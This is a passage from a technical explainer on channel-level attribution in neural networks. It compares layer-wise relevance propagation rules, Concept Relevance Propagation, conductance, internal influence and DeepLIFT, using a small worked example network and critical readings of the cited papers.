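In the example without the bias, ε = 0.1 doubles the denominator, and the inputs get 25 and −24.5 instead of 50 and −49. These add up to 0.5 rather than 1, so ε has absorbed half of the unit's relevance that would otherwise go to the channels, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all of it.

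The alpha-beta rule avoids the problem by never letting positive and negative inputs cancel in the denominator. It divides relevance among the positive inputs and among the negative inputs separately:

Ri = Σj (α · zij⁺ / zj⁺ − β · zij⁻ / zj⁻) · Rj

The superscripts + and − mark the positive and negative parts, and zj⁺ and zj⁻ are their totals. Samek and colleagues write the rule this way and require α − β = 1. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1. The setting α = 2, β = 1 in the first version is therefore α = 2, β = −1 in the second, so it is easy to copy the wrong sign for β.

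With α = 1 and β = 0, inputs with negative contributions receive no relevance. In the small network, b1 receives the whole logit because it is the only positive contributor, and it passes all of it to a1, its only positive input. The scores are therefore 4 for a1 and 0 for a2, even though a2 lowers the logit along both of its routes.

The positive-only rule can nevertheless be derived by deep Taylor decomposition, which Samek and colleagues outline. The derivation assumes that a unit's relevance is its activation times a positive constant. Its reference point is found by starting from the actual activations and turning down all the inputs with positive weights together until the unit is almost silent. A first-order Taylor expansion then attributes the unit's relevance to the inputs that changed, in proportion to their positive contributions. Inputs with negative weights get nothing because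 they did not change. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to identify which inputs kept a unit active, but it doesn't identify what held the unit back. The derivation also requires positive relevance, so it doesn't cover b2 when an exact split at the top layer gives b2 a relevance of −2.

Samek and colleagues found that α = 2 and β = 1 gave sharp heat maps and worked well for many networks, and this setting keeps negative evidence. If we use it in both layers of the small network and count the bias as a negative input, a1 gets 12, a2 gets −12 and the bias gets 4. The signs are right, but a1's score is twice as large as under the basic rule, and a2's is three times as large. Whenever a unit with relevance R has both positive and negative inputs, this setting sends 2R to the positive ones and −R to the negative ones. The sizes of the scores therefore depend partly on how many layers the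 relevance has crossed.

The gamma rule is a gentler option. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) describe it in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* as favouring positive evidence over negative. It multiplies each positive weight by 1 + γ before computing the fractions and leaves negative weights alone. At γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule. With γ = 0.25, the inputs to b1 count as 5 and −1 instead of 4 and −1, so b1 passes relevance of 7.5 to a1 and −1.5 to a2.

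| Rule in the small network | a1 | a2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, bias in the denominator | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Basic, bias shared out | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| Exact split at the top, γ = 0.25 below | 6.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Exact split at the top, positive-only below | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Positive-only in both layers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 in both layers | 12 | −12 | 4 |

Every row adds up to 4, so we can't use conservation to choose between the rows. The score of a2 ranges from −12 to 0 for the same network and input.

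### Relative LRP removes the division

Nyiri and Gibaru regard division by small numbers as the main weakness of LRP, and they also object to having to tune ε, γ, α and β for each set of images. Their alternative, Relative LRP, multiplies where the basic rule divides. The message from unit j to input i is

(1 / number of inputs of j) · ai · wij · Rj

This formula needs no tuning and has no denominator that can approach zero. In the small network, the logit starts with a relevance of 4. Unit b1 gets ½ × 3 × 2 × 4 = 12, and b2 gets ½ × 2 × (−1) × 4 = −4. One layer down, a1 gets 24 through b1 and −4 through b2, a total of 20. Unit a2 gets −6 through b1 and −4 through b2, a total of −10.

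Nyiri and Gibaru state that this satisfies conservation up to a factor. That is a very weak guarantee, since rescaling would make almost any list of scores add up to the logit. Relative LRP also changes the relative sizes of the scores, because it multiplies each route's contribution by the activation of every unit on the way. The routes of a1 and a2 through b1, worth 8 and −2 under the basic rule, become 24 and −6 because b1 has an activation of 3, while the routes through b2 only double. A channel that feeds a strongly active channel therefore gets extra credit, even if that activation has little effect on the logit relative to its size.

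Residual networks such as ResNet-50 need a further step. Each block adds its input to its output through a skip connection, so relevance travels down two branches. Without conservation, the relevance can shrink or grow by different amounts in the two branches, and simply adding them produced visible artefacts. Nyiri and Gibaru therefore rescale each branch so that its total relevance is the same at the start of the block as at the end. They acknowledge that this step reintroduces a division.

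To test the scores, they kept only the highest-ranked input values of each image, set the rest to black, and measured how often the network still gave the right answer. A network that separates cats from dogs reached 81% accuracy with the top 15% of values ranked by Relative LRP, compared with 62% for the next best rule. On ResNet-50, the epsilon rule overflowed unless ε was greater than 1, and an ε that large spoiled the maps. The overflow may partly come from near-cancellation, as in the example with 5 and −4.9, because the version they tested leaves biases out of the denominator and ResNet-50's batch normalisation acts as a large hidden bias.

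These results concern how the method ranks pixels, and a ranking does not change if every score is multiplied by the same number. They are weak evidence about channel scores because the sizes of those scores also matter, and because Nyiri and Gibaru did not test channels.

### Why different layers get different rules

People often use several rules in one network. Nyiri and Gibaru give the usual reasoning. The lowest layers are next to the pixels, so their rule should produce a smooth, readable map, as the gamma rule does. In the upper layers, either the gamma or the epsilon rule removes some of the noise. The epsilon rule does this by absorbing relevance where contributions are weak or contradict one another. A study of tissue samples, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the final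 fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Samek and colleagues conclude that no single rule suits every network and dataset, because layers differ in their nonlinearities and input ranges.

Most of this reasoning is about how pixel maps look, but a rule's position also affects channel scores, because a channel's score depends only on the rules used above it. In the tissue network, the epsilon rule alone determines the scores of channels that feed the final layer, while the scores of earlier channels also depend on the alpha-beta rule. If the alpha-beta rule ignores negative inputs, a suppressing channel can get a clear negative score if it is just below the final layer but no score if it is one layer further down. In the table, b2 keeps its −2 when the top layer splits exactly, but a2 gets no score for its effect on b1 if the positive-only rule applies below.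 A difference between two layers' scores may therefore come from the rules rather than the network.

### Separating the channels with conditions

Whatever the rule, ordinary LRP adds up the messages that reach a unit from all the channels above it. The score of 7 for a1 doesn't show that b1 supplied 8 and b2 supplied −1. In a real network the sum runs over hundreds of channels, and the final map over the image doesn't show what each one contributed. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found that maps for different bird species almost always highlighted the head or upper body. Such a map can't show whether the network used the eye's colour, the eye's shape or the beak.

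Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), extends something LRP already does at the output. To explain "dog", LRP sets the relevance of every other class to zero before it starts. CRP does the same in hidden layers. It lets relevance flow down as usual until it reaches a chosen layer, sets it to zero in all channels except the selected ones, and continues:

Ri = Σ (zij / zj) · Rj, with the sum over the selected channels j only

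In the small network, under the basic rule with the bias shared out, conditioning on b1 gives 8 to a1 and −2 to a2, which add up to b1's relevance of 6. Conditioning on b2 gives −1 to each, which add up to b2's relevance of −2. Adding the two maps gives 7 for a1 and −3 for a2, the ordinary LRP scores. CRP therefore keeps the same totals and shows how much of each comes through b1 and how much through b2.

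Conditions can apply in several layers at once, and a layer without a condition passes on all its relevance. Selecting b1 in one layer and a1 in the next isolates a single route, which carries a relevance of 8. A set of conditions needs one backward pass with some entries masked, so it takes about as much computation as an ordinary heat map.

CRP can also connect channels in neighbouring layers, as the decomposition tree does. The sum of all messages from one upper channel to one lower channel, over all positions in both, measures how much relevance flows between them. Unlike gAP's link score, this sum is in units of the logit, so it shows directly whether a branch supports or opposes the decision. It also starts from the upper channel's entire map. In the earlier example, where gAP followed the peak and found only channel p, CRP would give 5 to p and 8 to q.

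CRP still requires choosing which channels to examine. Achtibat and colleagues usually rank a layer's channels by relevance, from highest to lowest, and show the top few. Suppressing channels are at the bottom of that list, so a reader who wants to see them has to look there.

### Finding out what a channel responds to

A score and a map show how much a channel mattered and where, but not what it detects. To learn that, researchers usually look at the example images that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel has the most relevance, a method they call Relevance Maximization. The two sets can differ because an image can activate a channel strongly without the network using that activation. Relevance also depends on the class, so a channel can have one set of examples for "safe" and another for "puma".

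The combination gives a much more detailed account of a decision than a single map. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary map highlighted the head. CRP assigned the head to two channels, which the researchers named "red spot" and "black eyes", but it gave the most relevance to a dotted texture on the bird's body. It also showed that the "red spot" channel had picked up a red stripe in the tail feathers. The researchers chose the names by subjectively interpreting the example images, while the method produced the scores and locations.

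Channels with similar activations can also play opposite roles in a decision. In a VGG-16 network, four channels of one layer all responded to buttons and keys, and someone looking only at their activations might have merged them. On an image of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for the correct class, a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. On an image of a laptop, the roles were almost reversed. The fourth channel mattered for "typewriter keyboard". If the maps of two such channels overlapped enough, a decomposition tree would drop one of them and could lose the distinction the network uses.

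The researchers checked one of their examples by removing channels. The image, of the class "safe", had a watermark across the middle, and a map showed relevance there. They set the 20 channels with the most relevance in that region to zero, one after another. The network still recognised the safe, with less confidence, so the watermark helped but wasn't essential. This was one image, although the researchers present another where the network depended strongly on such an artefact.

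They then started from one of the watermark channels and searched for classes in which it had high relevance. Images of whistles, mops, screws and can openers had similar watermarks, often hard to see. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting the channel to stop the network using watermarks could therefore damage legitimate decisions, so they suggest a correction for specific classes instead.

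### A test with people

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether these explanations help non-experts. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of decisions on images with the border and had to say whether the border had affected the decision. The researchers recruited participants online in September 2022 and randomly assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods.

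| Method | Border mattered, participant said yes | Border did not matter, participant said no |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. CRP had the highest rates of the five methods, which included ordinary LRP and SHAP, and its lead in accuracy was statistically significant. But people who saw CRP explanations still blamed the border in 27.4% of the cases where it had no effect. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The Integrated Gradients group did little better than guessing but reported the highest confidence, about 77%, compared with 76% for the CRP group. Participants also rated CRP the least clear of the five methods.

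The size of the advantage should be treated with caution. The researchers write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences would become significant. If they made that choice after seeing some of the results, the reported p-values are too favourable. The CRP group also saw both conditioned maps and example images, so the study can't separate their effects. And participants knew which artefact to look for, as the researchers acknowledge, whereas someone examining a new network usually doesn't. The study is good evidence that a single heat map leaves people unsure about a border, but it did not test whether the relevance scores are accurate.

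### Do some rules lose track of the later layers?

In 2020 Sixt, Granz and Landgraf argued that many methods with a modified backward pass, including LRP with the positive-only rule, produce explanations that hardly depend on the network's later layers. Those layers determine which class the network outputs, so these explanations can't reveal much about the decision.

The objection follows from the arithmetic of the positive-only rule, under which all shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as in contribution propagation. Each step down therefore averages, and repeated averaging removes differences. Suppose every layer has two channels. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first channel below and 30% to the second, and the second sends 40% and 60%. After three layers, the first channel holds 58.3% of the relevance if it all started in the first channel and 55.6% if it all started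 in the second, a difference of less than three percentage points.

With negative shares, the difference between two starting points can grow at every step. This happens if, at each layer, one channel sends 4/3 of its relevance to the first channel below and −1/3 to the second, while the other channel does the reverse.

The small network shows the loss in a single step. If the weight connecting b2 to the logit changes from −1 to −2, the logit falls from 4 to 2. Under the basic rule, with the bias in the denominator, the lower layer's scores change from 6 and −4 to 4 and −6, so the opposition now outweighs the support. Under the positive-only rule, they change from 4 and 0 to 2 and 0, so channel a1 still gets all the relevance and a2 gets none.

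The damage should be smaller for channel scores than for pixel maps, at least near the output, because the relevance has crossed fewer layers. Convolutions also limit the damage, because relevance from one position can spread only over the part of the image that feeds that position. Conditioned maps for channels active in different places therefore stay different. Two channels active in the same place are harder to keep apart, and CRP's separation would be most useful in those cases.

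One reply is to limit the positive-only rule to layers where it does little harm. If the top layer of the small network splits relevance exactly and the positive-only rule applies below it, the same weight change moves the scores from 5 and −1 to 4 and −2, so both channels' scores now depend on the later layer. This is a good argument for mixing rules, though every positive-only layer below still averages.

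Binder and colleagues responded in 2023 to a related criticism based on the weight-randomisation test. They pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the activations in the lower layers unchanged. A channel with large activations will probably contribute a lot to the output even under random weights, so a correct explanation should change only in part. They also showed that uninformative maps can do well on such tests. Their argument makes a failed randomisation test weaker evidence against a method, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of averaging, which doesn't depend on that test.

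One can easily check whether a particular network's relevance scores depend on the class by computing the relevance of one layer's channels for two different logits on the same image. If the two lists are nearly proportional even though the classes have little in common, the scores mostly reflect which channels were active and do little to explain why the network scored one class above the other.

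## What does the conductance of a channel measure?

A channel's conductance measures how much of the change in the network's output passes through that channel as the input changes from a baseline to the real image. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of evidence, usually a black image. The calculation fades it into the real image in small steps and tracks how much each step changes the output. The baseline is the only choice conductance requires, whereas relevance propagation needs a rule for every layer. In the small network, a2's score ranged from −12 to 0 depending on the rule.

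### Integrated Gradients

Conductance extends Integrated Gradients, a method for scoring pixels that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced. Let x be the image, x′ the baseline and F the output we want to explain. The method follows the straight path

x′ + s · (x − x′)

as s runs from 0 to 1. With a black baseline, the images on this path are darkened copies of the photograph, and at s = 0.3 every pixel has 30% of its final brightness. A pixel's score is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the path:

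IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi ds

These scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Over a very short step, F changes by the sum of each pixel's gradient times the change in that pixel's value, and adding up all the steps gives the total change in F from baseline to image.

Averaging the gradient along the path gives the right attribution for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where gradient × input failed. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so its average is ½. The attribution to x is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, the whole output.

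In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores don't add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′), they violate completeness and the calculation needs more steps.

### From pixels to channels

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, carried this over to hidden neurons, where a neuron is one channel at one position. By the chain rule, a pixel's gradient is a sum over the neurons hj of any hidden layer:

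∂F/∂xi = Σj ∂F/∂hj · ∂hj/∂xi

Putting this into the formula for Integrated Gradients splits each pixel's score into one part per neuron:

Cond(i, j) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hj · ∂hj/∂xi ds

Adding these parts over all pixels i gives the conductance of neuron j, and adding the conductances of the neurons at every position of a channel gives the channel's conductance.

The easiest way to prove completeness is with a table that has a row for each pixel, a column for each neuron, and the values Cond(i, j) as entries. Each row adds up to its pixel's Integrated Gradients score, by the chain rule, and each column adds up to its neuron's conductance, by definition. We already know that the row totals add up to F(x) − F(x′). The column totals must have the same sum, since both add up every entry in the table, so the layer's conductances also add up to F(x) − F(x′).

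The argument works for any layer that every path from the image to the output passes through. In ResNet-50, this includes the output of a whole block, because the skip connection has rejoined the main path by then. Part of the signal bypasses the layers inside a block, so the conductances of one of those layers generally won't add up to the change in the output.

A single column of the table is also a heat map. Like a conditioned map in Concept Relevance Propagation, it shows which pixels changed the output through one neuron.

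### A cheaper formula

Filling in the table directly requires the derivative of every neuron with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operators to the software library TensorFlow, and their implementation scaled so badly that they limited one experiment to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed this obstacle by doing the sum over pixels first. As s increases, all the pixels move together, and the activation of neuron j changes at the rate

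dhj/ds = Σi (xi − x′i) · ∂hj/∂xi

The right-hand side is exactly what the sum over pixels contributes to the conductance, so

Cond(j) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hj · dhj/ds ds

This is a path integral like the one for pixels, but in the space of the layer's activations. With n steps it becomes

Cond(j) ≈ Σk (gradient of F with respect to hj at step k) × (hj at step k − hj at step k − 1)

Each step now takes one forward pass to read the activations and one backward pass to get the whole layer's gradients. Any deep-learning library can do both. Shrikumar and colleagues call this version Neuron Integrated Gradients. It returns only the column totals, so a heat map for a particular channel still requires a separate calculation.

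Conductance is practical to compute but not fast. On a network for handwritten digits, their implementation took 564 seconds with ten steps and 1,083 seconds with a hundred, while another method, DeepLIFT, took about 15 seconds. They expected better batching to narrow the gap.

With n = 1, the sum is the gradient at the real image times the difference between the channel's activation and its baseline activation. If the baseline activation is zero, this is gradient × activation. Using more steps changes the result only if the gradient changes along the path, as it does when a ReLU switches on or off.

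### The small network with a zero baseline

If we treat a1 and a2 as the network's inputs and start both at zero, then a1 = 2s and a2 = s along the path, so b1 = 3s. The other upper channel, b2 = ReLU(4s − 2), stays at zero until s = 0.5 because of its bias.

| Channel | Gradient of y before halfway | Gradient of y after halfway | Total movement | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
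| a2 | −2 | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| b1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| b2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

The conductances in each layer add up to 4, which is the entire logit because y is 0 at the baseline. Gradient × activation gave a1 and a2 scores of 6 and −4 and left 2 for the bias, because it used only the gradients at the end of the path, where b2 is open. Conductance gives the bias no score of its own, but the bias still affects the scores of a1 and a2 because it kept b2 closed for half of the path, which halved their contributions through b2.

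Using three steps instead of the exact integral gives 6.67 and −3.33. These add up to 3.33 instead of 4, a shortfall the completeness check would catch.

The basic relevance rule, with the bias shared out, also gives the scores 7 and −3. It agrees with conductance here because a1 and a2 rise in proportion to each other, which lower channels in a deeper network rarely do.

Suppose a single pixel p feeds both channels, with a1 = ReLU(2p) and a2 = ReLU(2p − 1). At p = 1 the activations are still 2 and 1, and the layers above are unchanged. But a2 now starts to rise only halfway along the path, and b2 becomes active at s = 2/3. The conductances become 7.33 for a1 and −3.33 for a2. So a channel's conductance depends on the layers below it as well as on its activation and the layers above.

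### Why the path has to come from the image

In the conference version of their paper, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) prove that a simpler method, which ignores the lower layers and follows a straight line from the baseline activations to the final ones, can contradict the pixel scores. Let F = x1 · x2, with both inputs going from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. Suppose a hidden layer computes h1 = x1² and h2 = x2, so that F = √h1 · h2. Since h1 depends only on x1, its score should also be ½, but a straight line in the hidden layer gives it 1/3. (Their proof has 2/3, apparently because it drops a factor of ½ from the derivative, but the conclusion holds either way.) Conductance gives h1 the correct ½ because it uses the values h1 takes as the inputs change, which are s² when both inputs equal s.

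They also show that any method that meets three requirements (completeness, linearity and a zero score for any neuron that never affects the output) must be a path integral or a mixture of several, so these requirements don't single out conductance. For pixel scores, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* claims that only path methods have a certain set of properties, but Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, show that this is false as stated. The claim relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes the total cost never falls as demands rise, but a network's output can fall as its inputs rise. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by also requiring that no input get a negative score if the output never decreases on the way from baseline to image.

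The choice of path matters most when two channels are needed together. If F = min(x1, x2), and x1 goes from 0 to 1 while x2 goes from 0 to 3, the straight path gives x1 all the credit because x1 is smaller throughout. The Shapley-Shubik method averages over the two possible orders of switching the inputs on, which gives each input ½. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* concedes that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

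A hidden channel can have nonzero conductance even if it is inactive on the real image. Pixels move steadily from baseline to image, but a channel can rise and then fall, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. Suppose the output is the larger of two channels, u and v. In the first half of the path, u rises from 0 to 5 while v stays at 0. In the second half, u falls back to 0 while v rises to 5. They cross at 2.5, so u accounts for the output's rise to 5 and its fall to 2.5, and v accounts for the final rise back to 5. Each channel therefore has a conductance of 2.5. But u is already 0 on the real image, so setting it to zero there would not change the output.

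I suspect few people reading "this channel contributed half of the output" would take it to include a channel that is off.

It is safer to read a channel's conductance alongside its activation, and to treat a high score on an inactive channel as describing what the channel does on the darkened images.

### Links between two layers

The same reasoning gives a link between a lower channel and an upper one. For lower neuron gj and upper neuron hk,

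Cond(j, k) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hk · ∂hk/∂gj · dgj/ds ds

In the small network, with the zero baseline:

| | through b1 | through b2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| a2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 6 | −2 | 4 |

Each row adds up to the conductance of a lower channel, and each column to the conductance of an upper channel. The entries are in units of the logit, like the links in Concept Relevance Propagation.

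Lundstrom and colleagues state without proof that the formula extends to groups of neurons in a layer and to sequences of neurons across several layers. Both extensions are easy to derive, because a group's conductance is the sum of its members' conductances, and a sequence needs one more use of the chain rule for each extra layer. One could therefore build a decomposition tree from conductances. Each step on the path needs one backward pass per upper channel, with the gradients of the other upper channels set to zero, so splitting three channels with 50 steps takes 150 passes.

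Lundstrom and colleagues work out in detail the link between a neuron and a patch of the image. They add up Cond(i, j) over only the pixels in the patch, and approximate this sum by changing those pixels slightly at each step and measuring how much the neuron's value changes. In a photograph with two traffic lights, they ranked the neurons of one convolutional layer of ResNet-152 by their link to the right-hand light and set the top 1% to zero. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the pixel scores moved to the left-hand light. Removing the top 1% by ordinary conductance instead lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the scores over a broad area. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that the patch links identify neurons tied to a particular place, not just neurons that matter in general.

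### Two examples that need correcting

Dhamdhere and colleagues use two tiny networks to show how gradient × activation goes wrong. Neither example works as printed in the 2018 preprint, and the 2019 version repeats both errors.

The first example is meant to show saturation, where a channel has already contributed to the output but small changes in it no longer have an effect. The network computes y = 2x and then z = max(y, 1), with x going from 0 to 1. But max(2, 1) is 2, so z is still rising at the end and gradient × activation gives y a score of 2, not the reported 0. The example works with z = min(y, 1). The output then rises with y until both reach 1, and stays at 1 as y increases to 2. The final gradient is 0, so gradient × activation gives y a score of 0, while conductance gives it the full 1.

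The second example is meant to show the opposite error, where gradient × activation gives a unit too much credit. The output is max(y − 1, 0) with y = x, and the input is 1 − ε, just below the threshold. The gradient there is 0, so gradient × activation correctly gives 0. To show the error, the input should be just above the threshold. At 1.01, the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1. Gradient × activation then gives y a score of 1.01, about a hundred times the output, while conductance gives 0.01.

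*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives a correct example of the same kind, with a threshold of 10. When the input is 10 + ε, just above the threshold, gradient × input assigns 10 + ε to the input and −10 to the bias. These contributions sum to the output, ε, but both are much larger than it in magnitude.

### Internal influence leaves out the movement

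*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) proposed a different score for hidden neurons at about the same time. The score, called internal influence, is the average gradient of the output with respect to a neuron over the set of inputs the user wants to explain. That set can be one image, all images of a class, or the points on the path from a baseline to an image.

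When the set of inputs is the path, internal influence is conductance without the factor dhj/ds, which measures how the neuron's activation changes along the path. In the small network, internal influence is 3.5 for a1, −3 for a2, 2 for b1 and −1 for b2. The a values add up to 0.5 and the b values to 1, and neither sum has a fixed relation to the logit of 4.

Internal influence can also have the wrong sign if we read it as a contribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues take a network whose only hidden neuron computes −x and whose output equals that neuron. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The neuron's internal influence is +1, because raising its value would raise the output, but its conductance is −1, because its value fell and lowered the output by 1.

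Leino and colleagues reply that this objection assumes completeness, which they see no reason to require of a measure of influence. They use "attribution" for contribution and "influence" for sensitivity. They add that in game theory, where such scores originate, one of two well-known measures of voting power doesn't satisfy completeness, and that the appropriate measure depends on how independent the voters are.

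Their reply is fair within limits, but a decomposition needs contributions, which influence doesn't measure. One of their own axioms requires an input's influence in a linear model to equal its coefficient, whatever the input's value.

Influence is useful for other questions. Leino and colleagues computed it for the difference between two outputs of VGG-16, "sports car" minus "convertible", and found the most influential channel in a middle layer. That channel highlighted the top of the car in most of the images. Their measure can also be averaged over real photographs, so it need not depend on how the network behaves on darkened ones.

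### DeepLIFT replaces the integral with one large step

DeepLIFT also compares the image with a baseline, but it uses only the two ends of the path. For a ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the gradient with a multiplier, which is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains that for the weighted sums in convolutional and fully connected layers, the change in the sum is the weighted sum of the changes in its inputs, and the bias cancels. A backward pass then multiplies the multipliers together.

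In the small network, the input to b2's ReLU goes from −2 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/4 = ½. For b1 it is 1. The lower channels get

a1: 2 × (2 × 1 × 2 − 1 × ½ × 1) = 7

a2: 1 × (−1 × 1 × 2 − 2 × ½ × 1) = −3

These are the same conductances, computed in a single backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule were highly correlated, and they also found the two similar for hidden neurons.

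They can still disagree, because DeepLIFT depends on how a network carries out a calculation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives two networks that compute the same function:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, f and g both output 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 in either network. The Rescale rule gives the same scores for f, but 2 and −1 for g. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the worry behind such examples, that the scores may reflect a network's architecture as well as the function it computes.

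*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* says that the chain rule fails for finite differences, but along a single chain of units the ratios do multiply correctly, because the intermediate changes cancel. The problem arises when a unit has several inputs that change at different points on the path, because the values at the two ends of the path don't show which input changed first.

The requirement has to be weaker for hidden channels because two networks may not have matching channels. Conductance depends only on the function from the image to the chosen layer and the function from that layer to the output, not on how the network computes them.

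DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately to deal with cases that both the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients handle badly. In the digit network, it predicted the effect of removing neurons better than conductance did, even though its theoretical basis is weaker.

### Glare, red and negation

Dhamdhere and colleagues computed conductance for the logit of the top label in GoogLeNet, an image network also known as Inception. Some channels had high conductance for images with quite different labels. Channel 52 of an early layer, mixed3a, highlighted glare, and channel 76 of a middle layer, mixed4c, highlighted red regions. A later channel that mattered for meerkats also had high conductance for a titi, a small monkey, where it seemed to focus on the eyes.

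They suggest that people could label every channel by hand and then explain predictions in plain language, for instance by saying that half of a prediction came from shape and about 20% from glare. The arithmetic would allow this, since the conductances of a layer add up. The labels are harder to trust, because the paper illustrates each of these channels with a couple of photographs, and a channel that highlights glare in those may respond to any small bright patch.

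Their second network was a CNN that classifies reviews as positive or negative, with 256 channels that each respond to patterns of three to six words. For the sentence "this is not good", three channels had high conductance that came mainly from the words "not good". To see whether these channels behaved the same way in other sentences, the researchers ran about 4,000 sentences from film reviews through the network and collected those that gave any of the three high conductance. The results included negations, but also weakened praise such as "mildly amusing" and some plain errors. The phrase "not bad" led to a different set of channels, which were more consistent. Nine of the ten sentences shown contain a word such as "never", "no" or "not".

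Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that the network understands negation and has channels dedicated to it. The evidence for dedicated channels is stronger than the evidence for understanding, because a channel that only detected the word "never" would produce much the same list. To show that a channel handles negation, one would want to see its conductance change when "never boring" becomes "never interesting".

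They also found that almost every channel had conductances of one sign, so it pushed the prediction toward either a positive or a negative review, but not both. This may partly reflect the network's design. Only one small layer separates these channels from the output, so the later weights largely determine the direction in which a channel can push.

### How much depends on the baseline?

All these scores describe a difference from the baseline, and a different baseline can change them completely. If the baseline in the small network is a1 = 1 and a2 = 1 instead of zero, the baseline logit is 1, which leaves 3 units to explain. Only a1 changes from this baseline, so it gets all 3. Channel a2, which scored −3 with the zero baseline, gets 0 because it is already at its final value.

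Real images have the same problem. With a black baseline, a black pixel stays the same along the whole path, so it always scores zero, even if it is part of a blackbird in the photograph. Likewise, if a neuron's receptive field is entirely black, its activation doesn't change along the path and its conductance is zero, however much the network relies on it. Neurons in later layers have larger receptive fields, so this should affect them less.

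*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends using a baseline on the grounds that people also assign blame by imagining the cause absent. It recommends a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output. This is easier to arrange for a probability than for a logit, which can take any value on a black image. The baseline should also contain no signal, and both black images and random noise meet this second requirement. If the baseline were instead a picture of a microscope, altered very slightly until its "elephant" score was zero, the explanation would partly describe the alteration.

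Lundstrom and colleagues review several attempts to do better. One averages the scores from a black and a white baseline. Another, by Erion and colleagues in 2021, averages the scores over many training images used as baselines, on the grounds that a blank image is unlike anything the network has seen. The scores then add up to the output minus its average over the baselines. This seems a sensible comparison for channels, because a channel that is equally active in every photograph will tend to score low. But the path still contains unnatural images, since the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure. A third approach gradually sharpens a blurred version of the image instead of fading the image in.

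Even with a fixed baseline, a tiny change in the input can make the scores jump. Lundstrom and colleagues use the function |x1 − x2| with a zero baseline. At (1, 1.01) the output is 0.01 and the scores are −1 and 1.01. At (1, 0.99) the output is again 0.01, but the scores are 1 and −0.99. Both signs reverse because the two paths run on opposite sides of the line x1 = x2, where the gradient flips. They prove that this can't happen if the gradient changes smoothly, but the gradient of a ReLU network doesn't.

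Anyone relying on a channel's conductance can test for both problems with little extra computation by repeating the calculation with a few different baselines and with slightly altered copies of the image. If the channel's sign or rank changes, the score depends more on the particular baseline and image being compared than on the channel.

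## Why do the methods give different numbers for the same channel?

The table below lists the scores for the two lower channels of the small network. Every row is for the same input and the same logit, 4.

| Method | a1 | a2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation alone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient × activation | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Decomposition tree, top channel only | 8 | not in the tree | 8 |
| LRP, bias absorbed | 6 | −4 | 2 |
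| LRP, bias shared out | 7 | −3 | 4 |
| LRP, positive-only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Conductance, zero baseline | 7 | −3 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, zero baseline | 7 | −3 | 4 |

Activation alone ignores everything above the channel, so it can't show that a2 lowered the logit. The other methods all work from the same material. Channel a1 contributes 8 through b1 and −2 through b2, channel a2 contributes −2 through each, and the bias of b2 contributes 2. The scores differ because of four choices:

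1. whether the bias keeps its 2 or the channels share it
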